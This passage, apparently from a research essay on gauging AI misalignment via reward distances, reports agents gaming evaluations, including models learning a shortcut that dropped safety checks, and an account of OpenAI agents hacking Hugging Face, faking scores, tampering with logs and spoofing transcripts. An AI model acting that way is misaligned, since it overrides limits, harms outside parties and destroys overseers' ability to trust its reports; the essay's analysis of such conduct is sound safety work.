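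In a controlled version, the partner follows a script, so the pair succeeds if the tested agent looks up the danger and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the pair, and the tested agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. Looking therefore pays for the agent itself only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 40%, the agent gives up 0.45 to gain 0.40, while its partner gains 0.60. Economists call this conflict moral hazard in teams. The effort is worthwhile for the group, but the agent who makes it receives too little of the benefit.

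Each model made 3,015 decisions with different fees and shares. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the danger when its share was just below the boundary and always did when its share was just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked it up in 46.3% of the cases in which doing so reduced its own payoff, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both had correctly answered every question about which choice paid more, and their stated reasons sometimes included keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. In the example with a share of 40%, an agent would look up the danger if it gave its partner's gain just over 8% of the weight it gave its own.

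Fable 5 behaved very differently when nothing was scripted. It looked up the danger in 55.6% of cases when there was no fee, in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, and never when the fee was 0.40. Its goals may not have changed, because even an agent that valued its partner's gain might keep its own reward if it predicted that its warning would not help.

### Assigned payoffs and trained goals

In the adviser, confidence and moral-hazard experiments, the prompt assigned the model its payoff. A distance calculated from that payoff, such as 0.36 for the most biased adviser, is exact, but it describes the instructions. It describes the model's goals only to the extent that the model maximises that payoff, and Fable 5 usually did not when doing so would have left its partner in danger.

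The assigned payoff is still useful to a principal who is worried about what the AI has been instructed to do. If a shop tells its AI sales assistant to maximise purchases, the customer can compare that instruction with her own interests. The comparison will be too pessimistic if training has made the model tend to protect customers, and too optimistic if training has given it a harmful goal that the prompt doesn't mention.

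The experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring what training produced, because the prompt told GPT-4o to decide for a user without saying which option was better. But the experiment measured choices, not a reward function. We can't tell from GPT-4o giving away 49 tokens how much worse it rates giving away 40 or 60. Observing more decisions would narrow the possibilities, though we can't distinguish goals from mistakes by behaviour alone.

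An experiment by Malenfant shows that a model's success on familiar tasks can reveal little about how it will do when the tasks change. He used a method called GEPA, in which a model revises its own instructions after seeing its scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its success rate from 22% to 100% this way, while the rate at which it looked up dangers fell from 51% to almost zero. It had learned that the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one, a pattern Malenfant had built into the task. Its success rate fell to 12.5% when he removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

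Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% on the original tasks, with each of three sets of revised instructions. Under one set, it looked up every danger and still succeeded every time after the regularity was gone. Under the other two, it hardly ever looked up dangers, and it failed once the regularity was gone, just as Muse Spark did. A principal who saw only the success rates on the original tasks could not have told which instructions were safe to rely on. She would have had to change the tasks or check how the agent reached its answers.

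### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the best-known recent case of AI agents doing serious harm outside a test environment, and it began in an evaluation rather than a product. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

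According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR inferred the agents' motive was to learn how the scoring program worked.

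This motive is hard to turn into a reward function. An agent whose only goal was a high score would have had a reason to study the scoring program, and so would one whose goal was to understand it. One could tell them apart by giving both a perfect score, since only the second would have a reason to keep studying the program.

Incident reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, do not seem to give reward distances. To calculate one in this case, OpenAI would have to assign values to outcomes it never planned for, such as an attack on another company. It would also need the agents' reward function. It could use the scoring rule instead, but training may have produced other goals, and inferring those would take experiments under varied conditions. The existing records would be unreliable evidence, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts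 METR examined were spoofed. The comparison would also have to include actions outside the test environment and a model of their consequences.

Suppose OpenAI did all this and arrived at the following values (the numbers are invented).

| Outcome | Value to OpenAI | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 |
| Fails the task | 0 | 0 |
| Fools the scoring program | −1 | 1 |
| Fools it by attacking another company | −100 | 1 |

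The distance over all four outcomes is 1.63, but it would be 0 if OpenAI compared only the first two, which are the ones an evaluation's designer would have in mind. It would still be 1.63 if the attack were worth −10 instead of −100, so a reader of the incident report would also need an estimate of the harm, and Hugging Face's estimate might be very different from OpenAI's.
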